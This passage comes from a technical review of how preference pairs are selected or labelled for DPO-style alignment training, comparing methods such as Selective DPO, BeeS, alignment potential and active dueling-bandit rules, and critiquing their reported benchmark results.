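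The Bradley–Terry model suggests why clear-cut pairs help most in a short training run. If the better response wins with probability $p$ and the model's implicit gap is $u$, a label pushes the gap by $p-\sigma(u)$ on average, as a soft label of $p$ would. At the first step of DPO, $u$ is zero for every pair. A label on A and C (the good answer about painkillers and the refusal) then pushes their gap by 0.42 on average in the right direction. A label on A and B (the two similar answers) pushes their gap by only 0.05 on average, because the labels for B cancel most of the labels for A. The advantage of clear-cut pairs shrinks as the model learns them, but a run of 5,000 pairs may end before that happens.

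About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rated gap below one point, so a strict filter would discard a lot of data. The team's method, MixDPO, keeps the closest pairs but trains on them differently. It sorts the pairs from clear-cut to close and applies DPO to those with a rated gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the remaining 7,387, so the model learns to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one.

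| Training of the Llama 3 model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after instruction tuning | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% | – |

MixDPO did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, about half of the data went to supervised fine-tuning, and the length-adjusted win rate was no better than before preference training.

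The team also tried ending the run before the closest pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate noticeably compared with stopping there, but changed the unadjusted one little. The paper concludes that close pairs contain useful supervision. That is true of the responses, but the result is little evidence about the comparisons, because if two responses are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the model imitates. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses from the same pairs would test whether the labels contributed anything.

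### Pairs that a model finds difficult

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) selected pairs by how difficult they were for the model itself, rather than by external ratings of closeness. They split a dataset into random halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to score the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged the scores. The score, called validation loss, is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the implicit gap in favour of the labelled winner. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the pairs with the highest validation loss.

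Difficulty in this sense is quite stable. The team followed 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, with four language models and ten samples of training data for each. The order in which the models learned to rank the pairs was much the same in every run.

On UltraFeedback, training on the easier half of the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Showing the selected pairs in random order worked about as well as showing them from easy to difficult, so most of the benefit came from leaving pairs out. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, however, found that sorting also helped.

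Gao and colleagues argue that the discarded pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, going from easy to difficult, and looked for the point at which the win rate peaked. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, with a reward model as the judge, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The best share would also rise if the larger models ranked the pairs more accurately, because harmful pairs would then be nearer the end of their lists.

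Wrong labels are the obvious alternative explanation. To test this, the team reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached them, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But the test can only show that most of these labels were not wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. If many of the pairs were near-ties, neither the original nor the reversed labels would give the model a reliable signal.

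A more selective correction is stronger evidence for the team's view. When they reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model, Llama's win rate rose from 18.2% to 19.1%, a much smaller gain than with Selective DPO. This correction still misses any pairs that both the labels and the reward model get wrong.

The formula for validation loss also shows that the closest pairs are not the most difficult. Suppose the scoring model has learned the exact gaps between the painkiller answers.

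| Pair and label | Implicit gap in favour of the labelled winner | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to C | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| A preferred to B | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B preferred to A | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| C preferred to A | −2.4 | 2.49 |

A filter on validation loss first removes pairs like the last one, where the model strongly disagrees with the label. It reaches close pairs later, starting with those whose labels contradict the model's ranking.

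### Keeping the smallest implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite filter, which keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. They rank the gaps by signed value, so −5 comes before 0.1. Validation loss falls steadily as the signed gap rises, so with the same scoring model both methods would put pairs in the same order, and Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues discard first.

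In practice, the two methods use different scoring models. Gao and colleagues train theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that goes against the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues take an existing Llama 3 model that has finished preference training and compare it with its earlier checkpoint. A low gap then marks a pair on which this outside model disagrees with the dataset or has no strong preference.

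They used the selected pairs to train a different model, the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3, with DPO. The table gives its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for four datasets.

| Dataset | 10% with the smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

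The selected pairs beat a random sample of the same size by about one point on each of the four datasets. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the agreement across datasets is more convincing than any single difference. Comparing the random sample with the full dataset shows how much of the apparent gain comes from using less data. On Skywork, the random sample scored 1.5 points higher.

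The method beat random selection by more when used to train reward models. A reward model trained on the selected tenth of Skywork scored 75.9% on RewardBench, against 71.9% for a random tenth and 78.1% for the full dataset. Reasoning scores were about 20 points lower with either tenth than with the full dataset. The choice of scoring model mattered little, since two others gave 74.9% and 75.0%.

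Qi and colleagues justify their rule by pointing out that the gradient weight is larger at a gap of zero than at any positive gap. However, they rank pairs by the scoring model's gaps, and in the model being trained, every pair starts with the same weight.

The rule may also select pairs that are not close. If the scoring model ranks more than a tenth of the pairs against their labels, all the selected pairs will be of this kind. One result hints that the pairs with the lowest gaps are poor training data. On SHP, which contains 385,000 pairs, the reward model scored 70.6% on RewardBench with the lowest 10% of gaps but only 62.8% with the lowest 5%. The smaller selection still contained about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork selection, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the lower score.

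Selective DPO was one of the baselines that Qi and colleagues beat, but their comparison put it at a disadvantage because they kept only 10% of the pairs for every method. Gao and colleagues, who introduced Selective DPO, kept 50% of UltraFeedback. They found that keeping a very small share gave worse results because it contained only the simplest pairs. Qi and colleagues also list low reward-model uncertainty as one of Selective DPO's criteria, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss alone.

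### Close pairs and contradicted pairs

Researchers have to test near-zero gaps and negative gaps separately to find out whether closeness or disagreement does the harm. *Less is More* did this with subsets of 2,000 pairs from three datasets: human comparisons of Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, and UltraFeedback. It measured one gap with a public reward model and another with a small language model briefly trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The paper found these two measures to be almost uncorrelated. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the responses of the trained model, a three-billion-parameter Llama, to reference responses.

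| Training pairs | Summaries | Helpful-and-harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest reward-model gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward-model gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward-model gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Widest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
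| Both measures combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs in the dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on close pairs gave results 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with strongly negative gaps gave results 15 to 57 points worse. A filter that removes both kinds may therefore help mostly by removing pairs with disputed labels. On the summaries, training on the most clear-cut pairs, those with the widest implicit gaps, also gave a lower win rate than training on random pairs.

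These results also count against the idea that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. Training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but stayed high on the near-zero pairs. The model easily learned the disputed preferences in the most negative pairs, and learning them made it worse. When these pairs are mixed with ordinary ones, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, they may look difficult because they contradict the preferences in the other pairs.

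The method that combined both measures, BeeS, converts each gap into a rough probability that the label is right. For probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the combined probability is

$$\frac{q_1q_2}{q_1q_2+(1-q_1)(1-q_2)}$$

Two values of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.3 combine to 0.63. A pair therefore ranks high only if neither measure gives reason to doubt its label. The formula treats the two measures as independent evidence, which is compatible with their low correlation.

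In a larger test, BeeS selected 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.5%, compared with 17.3% after training on the full dataset. Training on 6,000 random pairs gave only 12.3%, so the smaller dataset size does not by itself explain the improvement.

*Less is More* argues that wide gaps help because noise in the labels makes a model underestimate the true gaps. Suppose the labeller perceives a gap of 2.4 as 4.4 half the time and as 0.4 the other half. The better response then wins 79% of the time, and a model fitted to these labels learns a gap of only 1.3. With the same noise, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.08. Selecting pairs with wide measured gaps pushes the estimates up, because it favours pairs for which the noise happened to agree with the true preference. The two errors partly offset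 each other, but they may not cancel completely.

The harm from negative implicit gaps is hard to reconcile with the results of Qi and colleagues, whose selection puts such pairs first. Differences between the scoring models may explain the conflict. When a label disagrees with a model briefly trained on the same dataset, the label may be wrong. Disagreement with a well-trained outside model may also mean that the dataset contains something new to learn. Scoring the same pairs with both models would test this explanation.

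### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues combine a reward-model gap with an implicit gap in a different way. Their "alignment potential" is

$$M_{AP} = |\text{reward-model gap}| - |\text{implicit gap}|$$

The reward-model gap represents how strongly the language model should learn to prefer one response over the other, and the implicit gap represents how strongly it already does. A developer scores each pair by subtracting the implicit gap from the reward-model gap, then keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Wide reward-model gaps and small implicit gaps both raise the score, which fits both earlier findings.

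The next table shows the four combinations for the painkiller answers. The last column gives $p - \sigma(u)$, the average push in favour of A if repeated labels follow the reward model's probabilities.

| Pair and state of the language model | Reward-model gap | Implicit gap | Alignment potential | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, not yet learned | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.39 |
| A and C, already learned | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
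| A and B, no strong preference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A and B, strong preference for detail | 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.8 | −0.33 |

Selecting pairs by the reward-model gap alone does not separate the first row from the second, and using only the implicit gap does not separate it from the third. Alignment potential ranks the first row clearly above both.

Alignment potential ranks the last row lowest, although the model could still learn from this pair. The model treats a small difference in detail as a large difference in quality, an error that a balanced set of labels would correct. Tie training would therefore select the pair early. In most preference datasets, however, the pair has only one label. If that label favours A, training will widen a gap that is already too wide, so the low ranking is correct for ordinary DPO.

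The absolute values in the formula protect against wrong labels. For the question about Zulu soldiers, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the pair's score would be 11.7, well above average. With them, it is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues selected the top 10% of pairs with each version of the formula and asked GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the formula used absolute values.

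The drawback of this protection is that the rule skips the language model's confident mistakes as well as the reward model's. If the reward model correctly rates A above C by 2.4 and the language model wrongly rates C above A by 2.4, the score is zero, about the same as for a pair the model has already learned.

In a preliminary test, the team selected 40% of a dataset of about 60,000 pairs and trained with SimPO. Selecting pairs by alignment potential rather than at random raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either gap alone also helped, but less.

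When the team applied the score to newly generated data, the gain from selecting pairs depended on the training method. Llama began with pairs for 10,000 prompts, and the team added pairs for 10,000 more. With SimPO, extra pairs chosen by alignment potential gave a length-adjusted win rate of 43.8%, compared with 41.1% for pairs chosen by reward-model gap and 35.8% for unselected pairs from UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the figures were 42.8%, 40.0% and 42.7%, in the same order, so choosing by alignment potential brought almost no gain over the unselected pairs. The score uses SimPO's implicit reward, so it may suit SimPO training better.

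Huang and colleagues prove that choosing the pair with the largest error at each step takes fewer than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof applies to a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response and exact knowledge of the true rewards. It also measures error as the absolute difference between the signed gaps, so it would select pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way, which alignment potential ignores. The proof therefore supports the general idea of choosing pairs by their error better than it supports the alignment potential formula.

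The practical formula also needs a value for $\beta$, which multiplies the implicit gap. A very small $\beta$ makes the formula rank pairs by reward-model gap, and a very large one makes it rank them by implicit gap. A developer using alignment potential therefore still has to choose how much weight to give each measure.

BeeS would rank some of the same pairs quite differently, because it prefers pairs on which both gaps are wide. It measures the implicit gap after some preference training, as a second check on the label, so a small gap is a reason to doubt the label. Alignment potential measures the implicit gap before training, to find out what the model already separates, so a small gap suggests that the model has room to improve.

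### Preference variance and influence

A developer can also ask how useful a prompt is before looking at any particular pair. Preference variance measures how much the outcome of a comparison would vary across pairs of responses to the same prompt:

$$\operatorname{PVar}(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{y,y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Here the language model writes $y$ and $y'$ independently, and a reward model supplies $r$. Suppose half of the model's responses to the painkiller question are like A and the other half are like C. Half of all pairs then contain two similar responses and have a win probability of 0.5, while the rest have a win probability of 0.92 or 0.08, so the variance of the win probability is 0.087. If the other half are like B instead of C, the variance is 0.001.

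A prompt with low preference variance therefore produces almost only close pairs, as measured by the reward model. Variance also falls when the language model has mostly learned what to do. If 95% of its responses are like A and only 5% are like C, the variance drops to 0.017. Unlike a single reward-model gap, preference variance partly reflects the model's current behaviour. But like any measure that relies on a reward model, it has a weakness: the reward model may give the same score to A and D, the answer with the dangerous dose.

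Influence-based valuation asks directly whether a pair improves the model. The developer sets aside trusted validation data and estimates how one training step on a pair would change the loss on it. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}},\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i\big\rangle$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training pair $i$. A pair helps if its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient. The gap affects only the size of the training gradient, through the weight $1-\sigma(u)$. A correct label and a wrong one can both have a weight of 0.5 and move the validation loss in opposite directions. That is why a rule based on the weight alone can select harmful pairs.

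Influence also depends on the state of the model, so a clear-cut pair may have high influence at the start of training and almost none once the model has learned it. The estimate depends on the validation data too. If the validation labels favour long responses, pairs whose preferred response is longer will appear valuable. Calculating and comparing gradients for every pair also takes more computation than reading off a gap.

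### Raising the threshold

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* applied one rule for selecting pairs at different levels of strictness. In each of three rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote several responses to each prompt. GPT-4o added one of its own and scored them all from 0 to 6. The preferred response in a pair generally needed a score of at least 5, and the rejected one had to score lower by a minimum gap.

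| Minimum rated gap | Pairs selected | Average score of rejected responses | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates against GPT-4o are all within 2.4 points of each other. The standard error of an unadjusted win rate in this study is up to 1.9 points, and the team ran each setting only once, so no threshold is clearly best. Most of the pairs do seem to have been unnecessary, since the strictest setting used about 1% as many as the loosest and did at least as well. At a batch size of 32, that was enough for only 57 training steps.

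This does not mean that close and clear-cut pairs are equally useful, because every setting allowed the clear-cut pairs and lower thresholds added closer ones. Judging by the counts, about 60% of the pairs at the lowest threshold had a gap of less than two points. Adding them brought no visible benefit and did no obvious damage. The sweep included no model trained only on close pairs and none trained without a threshold.

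The sweep also helps separate the effect of a wider contrast from that of better preferred responses. In most datasets, a clear-cut pair is likely to have both a better preferred response and a worse rejected response than a close pair, so a model may improve because it sees better writing rather than a wider contrast. In the sweep, the average score of the preferred responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, while that of the rejected responses fell from 3.7 to 0.9. The quality of the rejected responses had little effect on the win rate. However, the number of pairs also fell, so a benefit from worse rejected responses could have offset a loss from having less data.

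The source of the responses seemed to matter more than the threshold. In a separate set of runs, the team removed GPT-4o's own responses from the candidates, and the length-adjusted win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%. That drop is nearly three times the full range of results in the threshold sweep, although the unadjusted win rate fell by less than one point.

### When both responses become less likely

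DPO can widen the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. The loss still decreases when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further.

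Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The difference between these changes is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the gap. But the gap can grow while both responses become less likely. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and point in similar directions, with a dot product of 1.6, the preferred response changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so the gap grows by 1.8. If gradients of the same lengths were at right angles, the preferred response would rise by 1.

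*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* draws on earlier work to attribute the trouble with close pairs to displacement. Supervised fine-tuning avoids displacement because it directly raises the probability of the preferred response. However, displacement depends on how similar the two responses' gradients are, not on how much the responses differ in quality. A detailed answer and a kind answer can be equally good but have very different gradients, and two nearly identical answers can differ greatly in quality because one contains a dangerous number. Filtering pairs by their rated gap therefore removes those that cause displacement only to the extent that responses with similar scores also have similar text.

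Displacement also occurs with clear-cut pairs. *Less is More* reports a run in which the team trained Mistral 7B on 6,000 pairs with wide gaps, using a small $\beta$ of 0.01. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4,600. The implicit gap therefore reached about

$$0.01 \times \big[(-1{,}000) - (-4{,}000)\big] = 30$$

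which makes the DPO loss almost zero. By this measure, training had succeeded. In fact the model sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data avoided the problem. An experiment that changes the gaps in the data but keeps one learning rate may therefore be testing which subset suits that rate.

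### Length and the choice of judge

AI judges tend to favour longer responses, so a selection rule can appear to work because it makes the model write more. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO leads to longer responses. In their test with Llama 3 8B, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.5% to 25.3% before adjusting for length and from 18.2% to 24.9% after, so most of the gain remained.

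*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reported a different result with the same type of model and dataset, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Selective DPO raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. The change of judge may partly explain the difference, since the length-adjusted score for ordinary DPO was also about half of what Gao and colleagues reported.

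Length does not explain every result. A reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on the longest 10% of pairs in Skywork did much worse than one trained on the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Dividing each implicit reward by response length made their selection slightly worse. In the threshold sweep, average response length fell from 2,978 to 2,542 characters as the minimum gap rose, while the length-adjusted win rate stayed about the same.

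The sweep has a different problem with its judge, because GPT-4o wrote some of the training responses and scored all of them before judging the trained models. If it favors text like its own, that bias will affect both the selected pairs and the final win rates. Changing the threshold cannot reveal the bias, because GPT-4o supplies the scores at every threshold.

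## Experiments that choose which pairs to label

Filtering a finished dataset saves training time but not labelling costs, because someone has already judged every pair. In active selection, a developer uses a model's current predictions to decide which pairs to have labelled. Because the labels don't exist yet, the developer can't select pairs by whether the label agrees with the model's ranking, as a filter can.

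### The selection loop

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs. The active rules among them ran in a loop of five steps:

1. Thirty open-weight language models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer a prompt.
2. A reward model predicts the reward of each response and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
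4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The reward model trains on the new label and all earlier ones.

Each pass through the loop handles 64 prompts, and the main experiment covered about 60,000.

The uncertainty comes from an ensemble of 20 small networks, or heads, trained on the same task on top of one frozen reward model. Each head turns the frozen model's representation of a response into a score. The average score is the predicted reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. The heads start from different random parameters, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting point, so they agree only where training on the labels has made their scores similar. Another penalty keeps all scores centred near zero. Without it, two heads could differ by a constant, which would increase the measured uncertainty without affecting any comparison.

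### Two kinds of uncertainty

A developer may be unable to predict a label for two reasons. The reward model may have been trained on too few similar pairs, a problem called epistemic uncertainty, which more labels reduce. The two responses may also be so close that annotators disagree, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, more labels on A and B, the two similar answers about painkillers, would establish that their gap is 0.2, but the next annotator would still pick A only 55% of the time.

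An ensemble can help separate the two. Suppose half of the heads predict one gap for a pair and the other half predict a different gap. The table compares three measures of how useful a label would be.

| Gaps predicted by the two halves | Entropy of the label (bits) | Disagreement about the winner | Information about which half is right (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
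| 2.4 and −2.4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

Entropy is nearly the same in all three rows, so uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish a known near-tie from a pair the model has learned nothing about. The third column is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of heads that predict a win for the first response. It correctly gives zero to the known near-tie but scores a trivial disagreement between heads the same as a serious one. Only the expected information gain, in the last column, distinguishes all three cases.

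In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents in simulated environments from people's comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They asked about the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. They wrote that developers would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) tried both $p(1-p)$ and expected information gain, estimated from the ensemble.

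Even a good ensemble depends on an assumption about where the noise comes from. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual assumption, that every response has a definite reward and all the randomness lies in the label. Any disagreement among the heads then counts as missing knowledge. But if annotators are evenly split between strong, opposite preferences, all the heads will predict a reward gap of zero once there are enough labels. The selection rule will then treat the pair as a well-understood near-tie and stop selecting it for labeling.

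### Rules for choosing a pair

Several of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested come from the dueling-bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best option without choosing bad ones too often.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the pool for the painkiller question contains A, B, C (the curt refusal) and a new response E, whose unusual format makes the heads disagree.

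| Response | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| E | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

Let $r^-(y)$ and $r^+(y)$ be the ends of the range for response $y$. The chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is lowest when $y$ is at the bottom of its range and $y'$ at the top, and highest in the opposite case. The joint-uncertainty rule, InfoMax, picks the pair for which these two chances are furthest apart:

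$$\sigma\big(r^+(y)-r^-(y')\big) - \sigma\big(r^-(y)-r^+(y')\big)$$

It picks E and C, because E's chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.94. For A and B the range is only 0.45 to 0.65.

Double Thompson sampling draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different response has the highest value. In this example only A and B can win a draw, so it compares them. A related rule, MaxMinLCB, takes the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent against which that chance is lowest, which again gives A and B. Both rules are designed to find the best response, and the better they get at finding it, the more often they compare two excellent responses.

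Melikidze and colleagues proposed two rules that favour pairs with wide gaps instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the response with the highest draw in one round and pairs it with the response that has the lowest draw in a new round. This gives A and C about four times in five and occasionally includes B or E. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the pair that maximises $\sigma(r^+(y)-r^-(y'))$. It also chooses A and C, whose gap could be as wide as 3.1.

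The ranges describe single responses, which is a weakness for the joint-uncertainty rule in particular. Suppose the pool also contained a reworded copy of E. Even if every head gave the two texts the same score, so that their gap was known to be zero, the formula would give a range of 0.08 to 0.92 for E's chance of beating its copy, and the rule would choose this useless pair over all others. A rule that measured the spread of the heads' predicted gaps would avoid this mistake.

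Zhao and Jun's design labels close pairs only while their order is uncertain, and none of the nine methods works this way.

### Language models trained on the selected pairs

To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, with DPO on each set of pairs. They tested each resulting model on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a separate reward model on each set and tested it on RewardBench 2. All benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives gains over the starting model. The rated gap is the difference between the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses on the judge's five-point scale.

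| Selection rule | Rated gap | Mean gain on four benchmarks | Mean gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| Joint uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
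| Largest optimistic gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 responses | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 |

The three dueling-bandit rules chose the closest pairs and did worse than random selection on the four benchmarks, while the gap-seeking rules did far better. The rejected responses differed most in quality, with an average score of 4.58 under double Thompson sampling and 1.97 under its reversed form. The preferred responses averaged slightly higher under double Thompson sampling (4.86, against 4.75 for the reversed form), so their quality cannot explain why it did worse.

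AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of the gap-seeking rules' mean gain. Without it, they still beat random pairs, but mostly because of TruthfulQA. Their advantage in mathematics and instruction following is much less certain. On IFEval, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.025 and DeltaUCB gained 0.017 over five random seeds, while the single run on random pairs gained 0.028.

The five-seed averages for the four benchmarks together were also lower, at 0.114 and 0.101. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of each active rule on the same benchmarks they report results on, so the figures in the table may be somewhat too high. Still, both averages are more than twice the gain from random pairs.

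Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the gap-seeking rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The rules do not save as much computing time as labeling, because they need a large pool of responses to choose from. Generating 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU hours, and scoring them all took another 600. A developer could cut scoring to about 40 hours by having the judge score only the two selected responses, but would still have to generate all 30.

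Diversity in the pool also mattered. Double reversed Thompson sampling was much less effective when the pool held only the 15 largest models, since no rule can find a wide gap between candidates that are all good. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30.

The advantage of wide gaps also depended on the loss function. The next table shows the mean gain on the four benchmarks from training on the same sets of pairs with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO.

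| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Joint uncertainty | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| Largest optimistic gap | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Switching from DPO to SimPO improved results with random pairs more than any selection rule did under DPO. It also cut the lead of double reversed Thompson sampling from 0.081 to 0.015, which is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. With IPO, the close pairs from double Thompson sampling did as well as random pairs. The close pairs chosen for joint uncertainty, however, wiped out nearly all of the model's ability in school mathematics. So part of the apparent benefit of clear-cut pairs may be specific to DPO at one learning rate.

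An AI judge supplied every label, which also limits what the experiment can show about close pairs. The judge, a large Qwen 3 model, scored each response separately from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average won. With whole-number scores, 14.7% of pairs in a test had tied. The team used probability-weighted scores instead, which removed ties altogether, so every near-tie got a winner, and the judge would name the same one each time. Human labels on such pairs would vary and largely cancel out, but a judge's consistent bias would remain in the data.

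The loop also benefited from a frozen base that was already a strong reward model. In a specialist field without a good reward model, the rules might need many labels before they could detect a wide gap.

### Reward models trained on the same pairs

The rules rank quite differently on reward-model results. Random pairs did well, with a gain of 0.278. The gap-seeking rules reached 0.312 and 0.339 in the main runs, but their five-seed averages of 0.277 and 0.282 were about the same as the gain from random pairs. Pairing a large Qwen model with a small one gave the best language model and by far the worst reward model.

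Close pairs gave mixed results here. Those chosen for joint uncertainty gave a gain of 0.297, slightly above random, while those chosen by double Thompson sampling gave 0.224. Large recent models reliably get high scores, so the heads' scores for them have low uncertainty, and the joint-uncertainty rule mostly picked smaller, older models whose quality varies. Double Thompson sampling mostly compared strong models, and its low gain fits Pukdee and colleagues' point that a reward model trained only on comparisons among top responses learns little about the rest of the range. Joint uncertainty also beat random pairs on two of three further prompt collections, but random pairs did clearly better on the largest, which has 272,000 prompts (0.360 against 0.306).

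Melikidze and colleagues plausibly attribute the failure of the Qwen pairs to a lack of diversity, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model can then predict every label by recognising which model wrote the text, as *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* also suggested. This shortcut doesn't work on RewardBench 2, where other models wrote the responses. It does less harm in DPO, because a language model may still improve by moving towards the larger model's style and away from the smaller model's.

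### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of pairing a larger model with a smaller one. It proposes that a language model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. If so, a developer can create a useful gap in quality without a judge or a strong model.

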